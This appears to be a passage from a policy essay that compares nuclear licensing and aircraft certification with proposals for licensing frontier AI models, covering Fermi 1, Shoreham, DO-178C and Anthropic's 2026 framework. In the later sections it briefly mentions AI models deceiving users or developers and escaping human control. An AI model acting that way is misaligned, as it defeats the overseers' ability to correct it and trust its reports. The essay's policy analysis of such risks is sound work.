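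The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in June 1961. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that the law required a definitive safety finding only before operation. At the permit stage, the AEC needed only reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could run safely at the site. The unions had argued that the AEC would never refuse a licence once the company had spent heavily on the plant. Brennan replied that the company was building at its own risk, and that the Court could not assume the AEC would neglect its duty. Justice William Douglas wrote in dissent that "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant,'" and thought the AEC would be under real pressure to license the plant once it was built.

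The research succeeded on the questions people had thought to ask. Experiments with a redesigned EBR-I core showed that the rise in power came from fuel rods bowing inward as they heated, and stiffer rods prevented it. Fermi 1 started up in 1963.

On 5 October 1966, as operators were raising the power, something blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. The operators shut the reactor down. Nobody was hurt, and no abnormal amount of radiation escaped from the plant. Engineers took more than a year to retrieve and identify the object, a piece of zirconium plate. Designers had added several such plates at the bottom of the vessel late in the project, partly to satisfy the advisory committee. The plates were supposed to keep molten fuel from collecting in a dangerous mass during a meltdown, but one had come loose and caused a partial meltdown. The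 reactor restarted in 1970 and closed for good in 1972.

Supporters and critics of the permit can both use this history. The company resolved the bowing problem on schedule, much as the AEC had hoped. But the accident came from a component that nobody had listed as an open question, and a research programme can only investigate the questions on its list. Precautions such as the containment building and the practice of raising power in steps protected the public without depending on a complete list. The reactor was far below full power when the accident happened.

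### Shoreham and the cost of refusing late

Douglas's worry about white elephants came up again at Shoreham, on Long Island. The Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in the 1960s at under $100 million and got its construction permit in 1973. The plant had cost more than $5 billion when it was finished in the mid-1980s.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where a reactor core partly melted, the NRC required workable plans for evacuating people near a plant. In 1983 Suffolk County, where Shoreham stands, concluded that no plan could get residents out safely and refused to take part in one. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, backed the county. The NRC still allowed low-power tests in 1985, which made the reactor radioactive before it was settled whether the plant would ever operate. In 1987 the agency changed its rules so that a utility's own emergency plan could be enough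 if local governments refused to cooperate, and in April 1989 it granted a full-power licence. By then the company had agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar. Shoreham never operated commercially, and customers paid for it through their electricity bills for many years.

The NRC relaxed a requirement that a completed plant could not meet, which is roughly what Douglas had predicted. Nobody can prove that it did so because the plant was standing idle, and it had a respectable argument that Congress had not given counties a veto over nuclear power. The case also shows why companies and regulators dread a late refusal, since this one wasted billions of dollars over a geographic problem that anyone could have raised in 1973.

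### One licence instead of two

The NRC responded to this problem by moving the hard decisions to the start of the process. Its rule *Early Site Permits; Standard Design Certifications; and Combined Licenses* (1989) created Part 52, under which a company can get a site approved in advance, choose a design that the NRC has already certified, and apply for a combined licence to build and operate the plant. The licence lists inspections, tests and analyses, with a pass mark for each. A test might check that an emergency pump delivers a certain flow of water. The company can't load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant has met every pass mark.

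The NRC's last decision before a plant operates is therefore much narrower than under Part 50. It checks whether the company built what the agency approved and no longer asks whether the plant is safe in general. By 2006 the NRC had certified four designs. According to the Federal Register (2007), the system was meant to settle safety issues early and make plants more reliable by standardising them.

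The 1989 rule, Part 52, has drawbacks. To keep plants identical, it prohibited changes to a certified design unless they were needed for compliance or adequate protection of the public. The NRC acknowledged that this would block safety improvements that went beyond adequate protection, unless a particular plant got an exemption. It loosened the restriction in 2007. Part 52 also limits the issues that opponents can raise at a hearing after construction, when they can see the actual plant. And it requires an essentially complete design at the start, so it suits reactors whose difficult questions are already settled.

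Part 52 also did not prevent expensive plants from being left unfinished. In 2017 the owners of two reactors under construction in South Carolina abandoned them after spending about $9 billion, although licensing was not the main reason.

The older system fits AI better. A Part 52 for AI would approve a training method in advance and then check that the finished model met its specification. To set the criteria for that check, a developer would have to know which measurable properties make a model safe. Pump engineers can state the flow that keeps a core cool, but AI developers have no comparable figure for the internal property that keeps a model from deceiving its users.

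### How understanding enters a nuclear licence

Engineers use computer programs that model neutrons, heat, coolant and fuel to predict how a nuclear plant would respond to the worst accidents, because they can't test the plant by causing one. They check those programs against experiments on single components or smaller copies of the system. Under the eCFR's *Analysis requirements*, which apply to plants using the newest licensing rules, a company must show that each program is reliable over the range of conditions in which it will be used. Accurate predictions of normal operation are therefore not enough to justify trusting the same program's prediction for a burst pipe.

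An extra rule, 50.43(e), applies to reactors that differ significantly from the water-cooled designs licensed before 1997, or that protect the public by novel means, such as cooling without pumps. Applicants can satisfy it in two ways.

An applicant can use analysis, tests, experience or a mixture to show that each safety feature works and that the features don't interfere with one another. This route also requires enough data to judge whether the applicant's analytical tools are accurate in normal operation, during sudden changes and in specified accidents. Alternatively, the applicant can test a prototype plant over the same range of conditions. The NRC can then impose extra restrictions on the prototype's location and operation, in case the test goes wrong.

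This requirement for understanding is strict but practical. A company has to explain its safety features well enough to predict how they would behave in an accident, and show that those predictions deserve trust, but it doesn't have to explain everything that happens in its reactor. If it can't meet the requirement by argument, it can do so by experiment, under tighter precautions. The interference test would have been worth applying to the plates in Fermi 1.

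The results feed into a probabilistic risk assessment, a method of estimating how often a plant will have a serious accident. Analysts list the events that might start one, trace the failures that would have to follow, and multiply the probabilities. Suppose a plant loses outside electricity once in 30 years. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50, and operators fail to restore power in time in one case out of five. If the generators fail independently, the core melts through this sequence once in 375,000 years:

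1/30 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/5 = 1/375,000

If a common cause, such as a flood, disables both generators together one time in 500, the chance of losing both rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0024, and the accident becomes six times as frequent, about once in 62,500 years. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. To estimate such risks, analysts have to understand the plant well enough to notice what its safety systems have in common.

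Adding up the frequencies of all such sequences gives an estimated frequency of core damage. The NRC's usual benchmark is no more than one case in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and no more than one large early release of radiation in 100,000 years. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2024) explains how these figures derive from goals for public health. In 1986 the NRC decided that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of accidental death. Americans then faced a risk of about 5 in 10,000 a year, so a plant could add at most 5 in 10 million. Analysts estimated that a large early release would have about a 3% chance of killing an average neighbour. One release in 100,000 years therefore means a yearly risk of about 3 in 10 million, which is within the goal.

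The benchmarks guide decisions but aren't legal limits, and the accident record gives some reason to doubt the estimates. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five cores, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years, although American regulators would not have licensed Chernobyl's design. Risk assessments are probably more useful for finding a plant's weak points than for certifying its total risk.

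### What changed in 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and decide on new reactor applications within 18 months. A 2019 law had already required the NRC to write licensing rules suited to any kind of reactor, and the resulting Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026. Part 53 is optional and leaves Parts 50 and 52 in place (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). NRC officials expect it to shorten reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of applying, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026).

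Part 53 replaces many detailed design rules with a requirement that a company identify what could go wrong with its reactor and show that its safeguards are adequate. For accidents outside a set of standard cases, the company can't rely on a single engineered feature, human action or procedure. But it can count the reactor's inherent characteristics as part of the protection, such as a tendency for the reaction to slow as the reactor heats up.

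The research test from 1950s-style licensing survives. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Issuance of construction permits* repeats the main findings of 50.35 almost word for word for plants under Part 53. The eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* calls for overall measures of risk that are "acceptable to" the NRC but gives no numerical limit. The NRC also dropped its plan to require a probabilistic risk assessment and now accepts other systematic methods.

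The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticises the rule for never defining "safe enough". The institute, which favours nuclear power, expects most companies to fall back on the familiar benchmarks, making them the standard in practice but not in law. It welcomes the rule's choice of methods because some new technologies lack the operating history needed for a full probabilistic assessment. AI developers also lack a long record of failures from which to calculate probabilities. The rule shows that a nuclear regulator can require a thorough safety argument without requiring a number that nobody can support.

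In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule on reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already authorised and tested. The executive order had called for the NRC to review only risks that were new in commercial use. Under the rule, a company may use the earlier authorisation to help satisfy 50.43(e), but must account for any change in design, site, hazards or safety assumptions. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes the rule as the first major change to the reactor regulations finalised under the order. This seems a sensible way to reuse evidence, provided that reviewers examine the differences closely.

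On 12 November the NRC made a more debatable change, issuing a rule that concentrates its advisory committee on novel designs and important safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The same committee objected to Fermi 1. It would still review a reactor as unusual as Fermi 1 was, but somebody now has to decide which designs count as novel before the independent experts look at them.

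Much of the rewrite was unfinished in the autumn. A 553-page proposal to overhaul reactor licensing came out in the summer, and Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, called it perhaps the most consequential in a generation. In September, gHale (2026) reported in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* that the changes would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants.

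### Why some people want nuclear-style licensing for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, argues that companies building systems that might escape human control should have to quantify that risk and show that it is extremely low, as nuclear operators must do for a meltdown. He wants the acceptable probability to be much smaller than for a meltdown because the possible harm is so much greater. If a company replies that it cannot estimate the risk because it doesn't understand its system, Russell regards that as a reason to refuse permission, as it would be for a reactor.

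*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Russell and others, 2024) describes how such assurance might work. The approach needs a mathematical model of the world the AI acts on, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system will stay within the specification or puts a limit on the probability that it won't. The model of the world must be reliable, but the approach does not necessarily require an explanation of every computation inside the network. A reliable model may be feasible for an AI that controls a chemical plant. It is far harder to build for a general-purpose assistant, whose surroundings include the people it talks to.

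Other supporters focus more on the construction permit, because they want a government to examine large training runs before they start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would require developers to submit a structured safety argument, which it compares to the safety cases that nuclear operators submit. A developer would describe the abilities and risks it expects, its security, and its testing plans. If regulators eventually had the power to approve runs, they would refuse any run unless they could confirm that its risks were low enough. The paper cites the existing approval of rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments as precedents.

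The timing matters because developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then a thief could steal it. Regulators therefore can't select risky projects by the model's abilities. The paper proposes selecting them by the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations at the time of writing. It argues that the burden would be modest because only a few companies do training runs that large, and only once or twice a year. That estimate is from 2024 and may already be too low.

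The paper also argues that large training runs are easy to find. Each item on the international list of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. A government could deny chips to developers that evade the rules. The author accepts that this argument would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the computation needed or developers learned to spread training over many sites.

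Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider separate approvals for training a model, publishing its weights and offering access to it online. They borrow from nuclear licensing the idea that a plant must include features to prevent accidents. For AI, these might include isolating a model from outside networks and blocking attempts to copy it out of the developer's systems. They also advise lawmakers to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Section 50.35 does this for nuclear plants by granting the permit holder permission to build without promising permission to operate.

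### A version of 50.35 for interpretability

Neither paper turns 50.35 into a rule about understanding a model's internal workings, but the translation is fairly direct.

| What the NRC must find before construction | What an AI regulator would have to find before a large training run |
|---|---|
| The applicant has described the design and its main safety features | The developer has described the data, the training method and the safeguards it will rely on |
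| The missing information can wait for the final safety analysis | The missing results can come only from the trained model, and the developer will supply them before release |
| A research programme addresses the open safety questions | The developer has named what it can't explain about the model's dangerous behaviours, and has a research plan designed to explain it |
| There is reasonable assurance of answers by the end of construction | There is reasonable assurance of answers by the planned end of training |
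| The plant can operate at the site without undue risk | The computers are secure enough to hold the model |

Training could begin with gaps in understanding, provided that the developer had named them. Release could not.

In the earlier example of a model that refuses 10,000 requests for help with a pathogen, the developer might list the cause of such refusals as an open question before training. A promise to "study refusals" would not be a programme reasonably designed to answer it. A better plan would set fixed points in training at which researchers test their explanation on a saved copy of the model. It would also state in advance what would count as failure and have outsiders check the results.

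A regulator should judge the list of questions as a whole, because reasonable assurance about each one can still leave a poor chance of answering them all in time. If a developer has a 90% chance of answering each of five independent questions in time, its chance of answering all five is 59%. With ten questions, it is 35%.

The same arithmetic gives developers a reason to list fewer questions. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that nuclear governance in Japan before Fukushima encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. An AI regulator could let outside researchers add questions to the list, and treat it as a serious violation when a developer conceals a known gap. Neither measure would help with questions nobody has thought of, such as whether a safety plate might come loose.

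Refusing a license at a late stage would waste less in AI than in nuclear power. If the NRC refuses to license a finished reactor, the owner can do very little with it. An AI developer could retrain the model, restrict its use, or at worst use the same chips to train another. But an AI model loses its commercial value much faster than a power station does, and a developer would argue that a few months' delay was as bad as a refusal. Regulators would therefore need to set the standard for release before training began, when nobody yet had a finished model to defend.

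They would also have to decide which step in AI development corresponds to loading fuel. A reactor can't melt down before it is fueled, but a developer's staff can use a model before its public release. If the second permission covered only public release, the developer could use the model internally for months with every question on the list unanswered.

### Can it work without a physics of neural networks?

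The main objection is that AI regulators would lack the kind of theory that nuclear regulators started with. When Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, they added material layer by layer, measured the neutrons, and predicted which layer would make the chain reaction self-sustaining. By the time the Atomic Energy Commission wrote its rules, physicists had equations that linked a reactor's design to its behaviour. A research programme could fill in missing values or test a new arrangement of fuel.

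AI developers have no equivalent. They can predict fairly well how a larger training run will improve a model's average success at predicting text, but not which dangerous abilities the model will have or why it will use them. On this view, a regulator could never honestly find reasonable assurance that interpretability researchers would answer a question by a certain date. Kierans and colleagues, who compare reactor meltdowns with an AI escaping human control, concede that the sources and likelihood of catastrophe can seem less clear for AI, but reply that better catalogues of AI risks make safety cases easier to adapt. Such catalogues help identify what might go wrong, but they contain no probabilities or equations for calculating them.

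A better reply is that when the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) adopted Part 50, its reactor licensing rules, in 1956, physicists understood the chain reaction but understood accidents much less well. Around 1970, small-scale experiments in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might bypass the core after a large pipe broke. By then utilities were operating or building dozens of big reactors that relied on emergency cooling. The AEC held long hearings and in 1974 adopted a rule that made companies use deliberately pessimistic assumptions in their calculations. Large-scale tests came later. The first full probabilistic risk assessment of American reactors appeared only in 1975, almost two decades after Part 50.

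While reactors were poorly understood, regulators required larger safety margins, strong containment buildings and distance from cities. An AI regulator could likewise require tighter security, slower release and narrower permitted uses for poorly understood systems, and relax these requirements as understanding improved. Section 50.35 requires a credible plan to answer particular safety questions, not a complete theory.

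This reply answers only part of the objection. The engineers who studied emergency cooling knew the basic laws of heat and fluid flow, so they had some idea how to scale up from small experiments and which assumptions were cautious. Interpretability researchers often don't know whether a result from a small model holds for a large one, or which assumptions about a network are cautious. So nobody can yet give a credible AI equivalent of one core melt in 10,000 years. A developer could produce such a number, but nobody could check the risk model behind it, and the number might well persuade people to accept a risk they would otherwise have questioned.

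The research test in 50.35 is more promising because a regulator can apply it to one behaviour at a time. The regulator may find reasonable assurance that researchers can explain a model's refusals, but not that they can rule out deception. If it followed 50.35 faithfully, it would then have to refuse the training run. Russell would accept that result, but a developer would call it a ban. As a compromise, the regulator could permit a run only slightly larger than the last one researchers had studied closely, and require another review before each further increase. Fermi 1's operators were raising the power in similar steps when the plate came loose.

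## The case for certifying AI as aircraft are certified

An aircraft maker can build a prototype and test it by cutting an engine during take-off with only a test crew on board, whereas nobody can melt down a power reactor to test its safety systems. American aviation law relies heavily on prototype tests. It also requires developers to be able to justify every line of any program that could bring down an aircraft. This rule applies only to software, but it requires a level of understanding that is stricter, in its way, than what the FDA's Animal Rule or the nuclear rule for novel reactors requires. Nobody can justify a neural network line by line, and an industry committee has been working on a substitute for the requirement since 2019.

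People who want an FAA for AI usually start with aviation's safety record. In 2024 *Certified Safe* reported two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, though the airliner's design was not at fault. Pilot training, air traffic control, maintenance and accident investigation also keep passengers alive, so certification deserves only part of the credit.

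### From the application to the airline

A company that wants to sell a new airliner applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which approves the design. The company and the FAA then settle the certification basis, the list of requirements that the design must meet. Most of these requirements come from the regulations in force when the company applied, so the rules don't change halfway through the project. If the company takes more than five years to get the certificate, it generally has to meet newer regulations.

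The requirements are very specific. *Certified Safe* quotes one requiring the company to show that a twin-engined airliner, once 400 feet above the runway, can climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% with one engine dead. Emergency lights must last at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Flight attendants must have some way into the cockpit in case both pilots pass out.

When regulations written for ordinary aircraft don't cover a new feature, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra requirements meant to make the feature as safe as the existing rules make everything else. The Airbus A380, the largest passenger airliner ever built, needed 32 of them, including some for the stairs between its two decks.

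The next step is a plan for how the company will show that it meets each requirement, whether by calculation, inspection, laboratory test or flight. The FAA should be able to see from the plan that, if everything in it succeeds, the results will cover every requirement. Agreeing on the tests in advance also makes it harder for a company to pick the most flattering ones afterwards.

The prototype flies under an experimental certificate, which allows research and compliance flights but no paying passengers. Before the official flight tests, the company must show that the structure is strong enough, finish the ground tests, show that the prototype matches the design on paper and hand over the results of its own flights. FAA pilots then fly the aircraft. The programme includes at least 150 hours of flying to check reliability, or 300 hours if the aircraft has a type of turbine engine that no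 certified aircraft has used before.

The FAA issues the type certificate if the design meets the certification basis and the agency finds no feature or characteristic that makes the aircraft unsafe. It can therefore refuse a design that meets every requirement in the certification basis.

The type certificate approves only the aircraft's design. The company also needs a production certificate, for which it must show that its factory can build aircraft that match the design, and each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 over Oregon because the aircraft had left the factory without four bolts that the design required.

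The next day the FAA grounded about 170 similar aircraft with an airworthiness directive. This is a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying, which the agency can issue when it finds an unsafe condition that other aircraft of the same design probably share.

### How the standard of proof rises with severity

Engineers list the ways each system on an aircraft could fail and sort the failures into five categories. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. The last column shows the matching level in DO-178C, the standard for aviation software.

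| Category | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to fly reliably | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much less margin for error, a much busier crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
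| Minor | Slightly less margin, slightly more work or some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 (a guide only) | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is. Companies estimate the probability of such a failure by combining the failure rates of individual parts, because nobody could fly a prototype long enough to observe a one-in-a-billion event.

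As with a reactor's backup generators, a common cause of failure can invalidate the calculation. Two independent control channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours have a 1 in 10 billion chance of both failing in the same hour. But if one failure in every thousand disables both, the chance rises to 1 in 100 million, ten times the limit.

### Why software gets no failure probability

A manufacturer that has tested thousands of valves can say how often one wears out and fails. Software doesn't wear out, and given the same input in the same state, a program does the same thing every time. If it contains a mistake, the failure rate depends on how often a flight produces the circumstances that trigger the mistake, and engineers who knew those circumstances would fix it. A backup control channel doesn't help much if it runs the same program, because one mistake can disable both channels at the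 same moment.

Aviation authorities accept compliance with DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011, instead of asking for a software failure rate. A program's level depends on the worst failure it could contribute to, and the level determines how much checking it gets. Developers have to meet 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B, 62 at level C, 26 at level D and none at level E. At the higher levels, someone other than the author has to do more of the checks. Compliance at level A is evidence that people specified, wrote and tested the software with great care, not a guarantee that it will fail only once in a billion hours.

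The developers write down what the software must do, break that into detailed requirements, and write code to meet them. They record the links between requirements and code, so a reviewer can trace any requirement to the code that carries it out and any piece of code to the requirement that justifies it. Testers base their tests on the requirements, because tests based on the code might only confirm what the program already does, including any mistakes.

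Aircraft certification requires more understanding than drug or reactor approval does, because a team that writes level A software has to know what every part is for. The team can know this because people wrote the program deliberately, one piece at a time.

### One decision at level A

The rule on structural coverage deals with how much of a program the tests have exercised, and it gets stricter at each level. Consider the ground spoilers, panels that rise from an airliner's wings after landing to destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. A simplified program might contain this decision:

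*Raise the spoilers if the aircraft is on the ground AND (the pilot pulls the lever OR the automatic system commands it).*

At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program, and one test that raises the spoilers is enough here. At level B, the tests must also make the decision come out both true and false, which takes two tests. Level A requires "modified condition/decision coverage", so the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the result on its own, which takes at least four.

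| Test | On the ground | Lever pulled | Automatic command | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Spoilers rise |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Spoilers stay down |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Spoilers stay down |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Spoilers rise |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, tests 1 and 3 only in the lever, and tests 3 and 4 only in the automatic command. Suppose the programmer accidentally reversed the automatic command, so that the program treats its absence as an order to raise the spoilers. Tests 1 and 2 would still give the right answers, and together they satisfy the coverage rule for level B. Test 3 would expose the mistake because the spoilers would rise on the ground without a command, which could happen during take-off.

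Measuring coverage also reveals code that no test has reached. Either the testers missed something, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. The rule therefore helps guard against behaviour nobody asked for, which people also fear from AI.

Checking software against its requirements can't detect a bad requirement. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw on a wet runway with a tailwind. To keep the spoilers from rising in flight, the designers had specified that the software wait for weight on both main landing gear legs or for fast-spinning wheels. The aircraft touched down on one leg, and the software, working as specified, didn't raise the spoilers until about nine seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died.

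### How a neural network passes without anyone understanding it

The program that runs a neural network can be very short. In a common design, it takes each artificial neuron in turn, multiplies the inputs by the network's weights and adds up the results. It then makes one decision, passing on the total if it is above zero and passing on zero otherwise.

That decision has a single condition. In a network with thousands of neurons, one input will usually make the decision come out both ways many times, so a single photograph of a runway could be enough to meet the level A coverage rule for this part of the program.

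A neural network's program could have perfect test coverage and still guide an aircraft into a hill if its weights were wrong. DO-178C's coverage rule doesn't apply to the weights because they are data, not code. The standard does require developers to check that data values are correct. They can check a table of runway lengths by looking up each runway, but nobody can look up what an individual weight in a network should be or name the requirement it serves.

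Very small neural networks can be checked by mathematical proof. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford studied 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that researchers had built for a drone collision-avoidance system. They proved that most of the networks would never give the all-clear when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of speed and distance. This is much stronger than a test because it covers every input in those ranges. But the method requires a network small enough to analyse and an exact statement of what the network must not do. Frontier models are far too large, and nobody has written an exact definition of "helping someone make a pathogen".

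### What aviation authorities are doing about machine learning

A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body based in the United States, has been working on a substitute. It began by working out what was wrong with the existing standards. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* analyses how and why engineers can't reliably use them for AI.

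The new standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America, will cover aviation equipment that contains machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), are due in June 2027.

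The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into three levels. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems cooperate with them, and Level 3 covers advanced automation, where the human user may be far away or absent (EASA, 2026). The A to E levels of DO-178C, by contrast, depend only on the harm a failure could do. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that it classifies AI by its level of authority, then adjusts how much assurance a developer must provide according to the effect on safety.

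EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. They cover Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, and EASA presents them as aviation's response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. For Level 3, EASA has only drafted technical guidance, on which it took comments until 12 August.

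The earlier guidance from EASA replaces much of the traditional tracing of code with "learning assurance". The developer first defines the conditions in which the network will operate. A camera system that finds runways, for example, might be limited to daylight approaches to paved runways in good visibility. The developer then has to show that the training data represent those conditions properly and that the network performs well on data it has not seen.

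The same guidance treats explainability separately. A pilot with seconds to act and an engineer investigating an accident need different explanations. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that the explanation should fit the safety context, and that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from its data and training. Requiring a level of understanding that depends on the context is more practical than asking developers to account for every weight.

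The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety in July 2024. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Engineers can test and approve a fixed version much as they would other equipment, but a learning system needs continuing checks. The FAA favours starting with low-risk uses and building on experience, and it draws on industry standards for the technical detail. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods, and a company can't certify anything under it.

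All this work assumes that someone can specify what a system is for and where it will operate. A developer can do that for a runway camera, but users may ask a general-purpose assistant almost anything. Aviation's software experts have also needed seven years to draft a first standard for the easier case. People who want to certify frontier models have therefore mostly borrowed the FAA's procedure rather than its software rules.

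### A type certificate for a model

*Certified Safe* contains the most detailed version of this case. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration that would oversee any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, through five phases separated by gates.

| Phase | What happens | What the developer needs in order to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The developer discusses its plans informally with the regulator | A report of how much computation it will use |
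| Before training | The regulator examines the plans, predictions and security | A training authorisation |
| Training | The regulator monitors the run while the two sides write the certification basis and the test plan | Both documents and a finished model |
| Showing and checking compliance | The developer runs the tests and argues its case, and the regulator checks both | A deployment card that states the legal uses, and instructions for continued safety |
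| After release | Further testing, incident reports and inspections | Continued compliance, since the regulator can suspend or revoke the certificate |

Aviation has no direct counterpart to the training authorisation, because a company doesn't need the FAA's permission to build a prototype. *Certified Safe* adds it to guard against theft. To get the authorisation, a developer must hand over the full specification of the model and its training data, commit to a timetable, and show that its safety measures and data centres are adequate.

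The developer must also predict how well the model will do on particular tests at set points during training, with a margin of error. If a result falls outside the margin, the developer has to revise its later predictions and perhaps tighten security. If a model equals the best existing systems only a third of the way through its training and is still improving quickly, the regulator can stop the run. Developers would have good reason to predict accurately, because guessing too high means paying for security they don't need and guessing too low risks a pause.

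These predictions are the closest the scheme comes to requiring developers to understand their models. *Certified Safe* accepts that a developer may be unable to explain a surprising result, and would let the developer restore confidence by predicting the next results correctly. Nuclear regulators judge computer models of reactors in a similar way. But a reactor model predicts how the plant will behave in an accident, while these forecasts mostly concern how an AI model's abilities grow with computation. A developer could get them all right with no idea whether the model would deceive its users.

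The regulator would have the complete trained model, including its internal workings, and could run any experiment the developer could. Its staff could therefore do interpretability research on the model, even though the developer would not have to. The regulator could also keep its choice of experiments secret and build a private collection of its own tests, much as FAA pilots make their own flights.

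*Certified Safe* proposes making the items in the certification basis as specific as possible. One item might set a maximum score on a standard test of bias. Special conditions would cover anything unexpected. If training produced a model that could browse the internet on its own, for example, the regulator might add a requirement that it obey websites' instructions to automated visitors. A developer whose model failed a requirement could change the model and repeat a large sample of the tests, or ask for a certificate covering narrower uses.

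### What Amodei and Anthropic propose

In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares current frontier AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He wants FAA-style testing in four areas, which are cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He includes the last because it could make the other three dangers worse. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release, and either a public agency or private firms under government inspection could do the testing. He would confine the blocking power to those four areas and protect it from political favouritism.

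The framework Anthropic published alongside the essay (Anthropic, 2026) is looser than the comparison with the FAA suggests. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test their own models in the four areas, publish the results, and report on overall risk at least every six months. An independent evaluator would regularly examine the models, read the uncensored risk report, question the company and publish a verdict.

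The framework offers options for blocking releases. An agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or had too little access, or if either the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then fine the developer, stop it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first, and could also forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk.

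An airliner without a type certificate stays on the ground even if the FAA has found nothing wrong with it. Under Anthropic's framework, a model can go on sale unless the agency steps in. If lawmakers took up the last of those options, the regulator would be like an FAA whose own pilots had found a dangerous fault but which could not act until somebody else reported it. Anthropic's reason is its fear of overbroad or arbitrary power, which is a serious concern when a few companies' fortunes depend on one agency. It also says that governments could start with a lighter system and strengthen it later. But Anthropic would be subject to these rules itself, which is a reason for caution about the limits it recommends for the regulator.

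Like the essay, the framework doesn't require a developer to explain how its model works internally. Anthropic wants companies to publish enough of their reasoning for readers to reach a similar view of the risk, and wants evaluators to get reasonable answers to relevant questions. An evaluator could ask what interpretability researchers had found, but a company could answer that they had found very little and still comply. The framework also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. That rule covers the model's behavior and applies only after someone has noticed the deception.

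Amodei doesn't expect the comparison with aircraft to last. If the most powerful systems come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", he writes, they will threaten humanity as well as public safety, and governments may need more aggressive measures. He doesn't list those measures in the June essay because he thinks regulating ahead of the evidence would be a mistake, but in his November essay he proposes controls that begin before release.

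The comparison is with nuclear material, not power stations. Governments control weapons-grade uranium mainly by limiting who may hold it, guarding it and tracking every kilogram. No test result would make it fit for general sale. If AI models became dangerous in that way, a certificate based on safe behaviour in normal use would not cover the main danger, which would come from whoever obtained a copy or from the model itself.

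### Can anyone write a complete certification basis?

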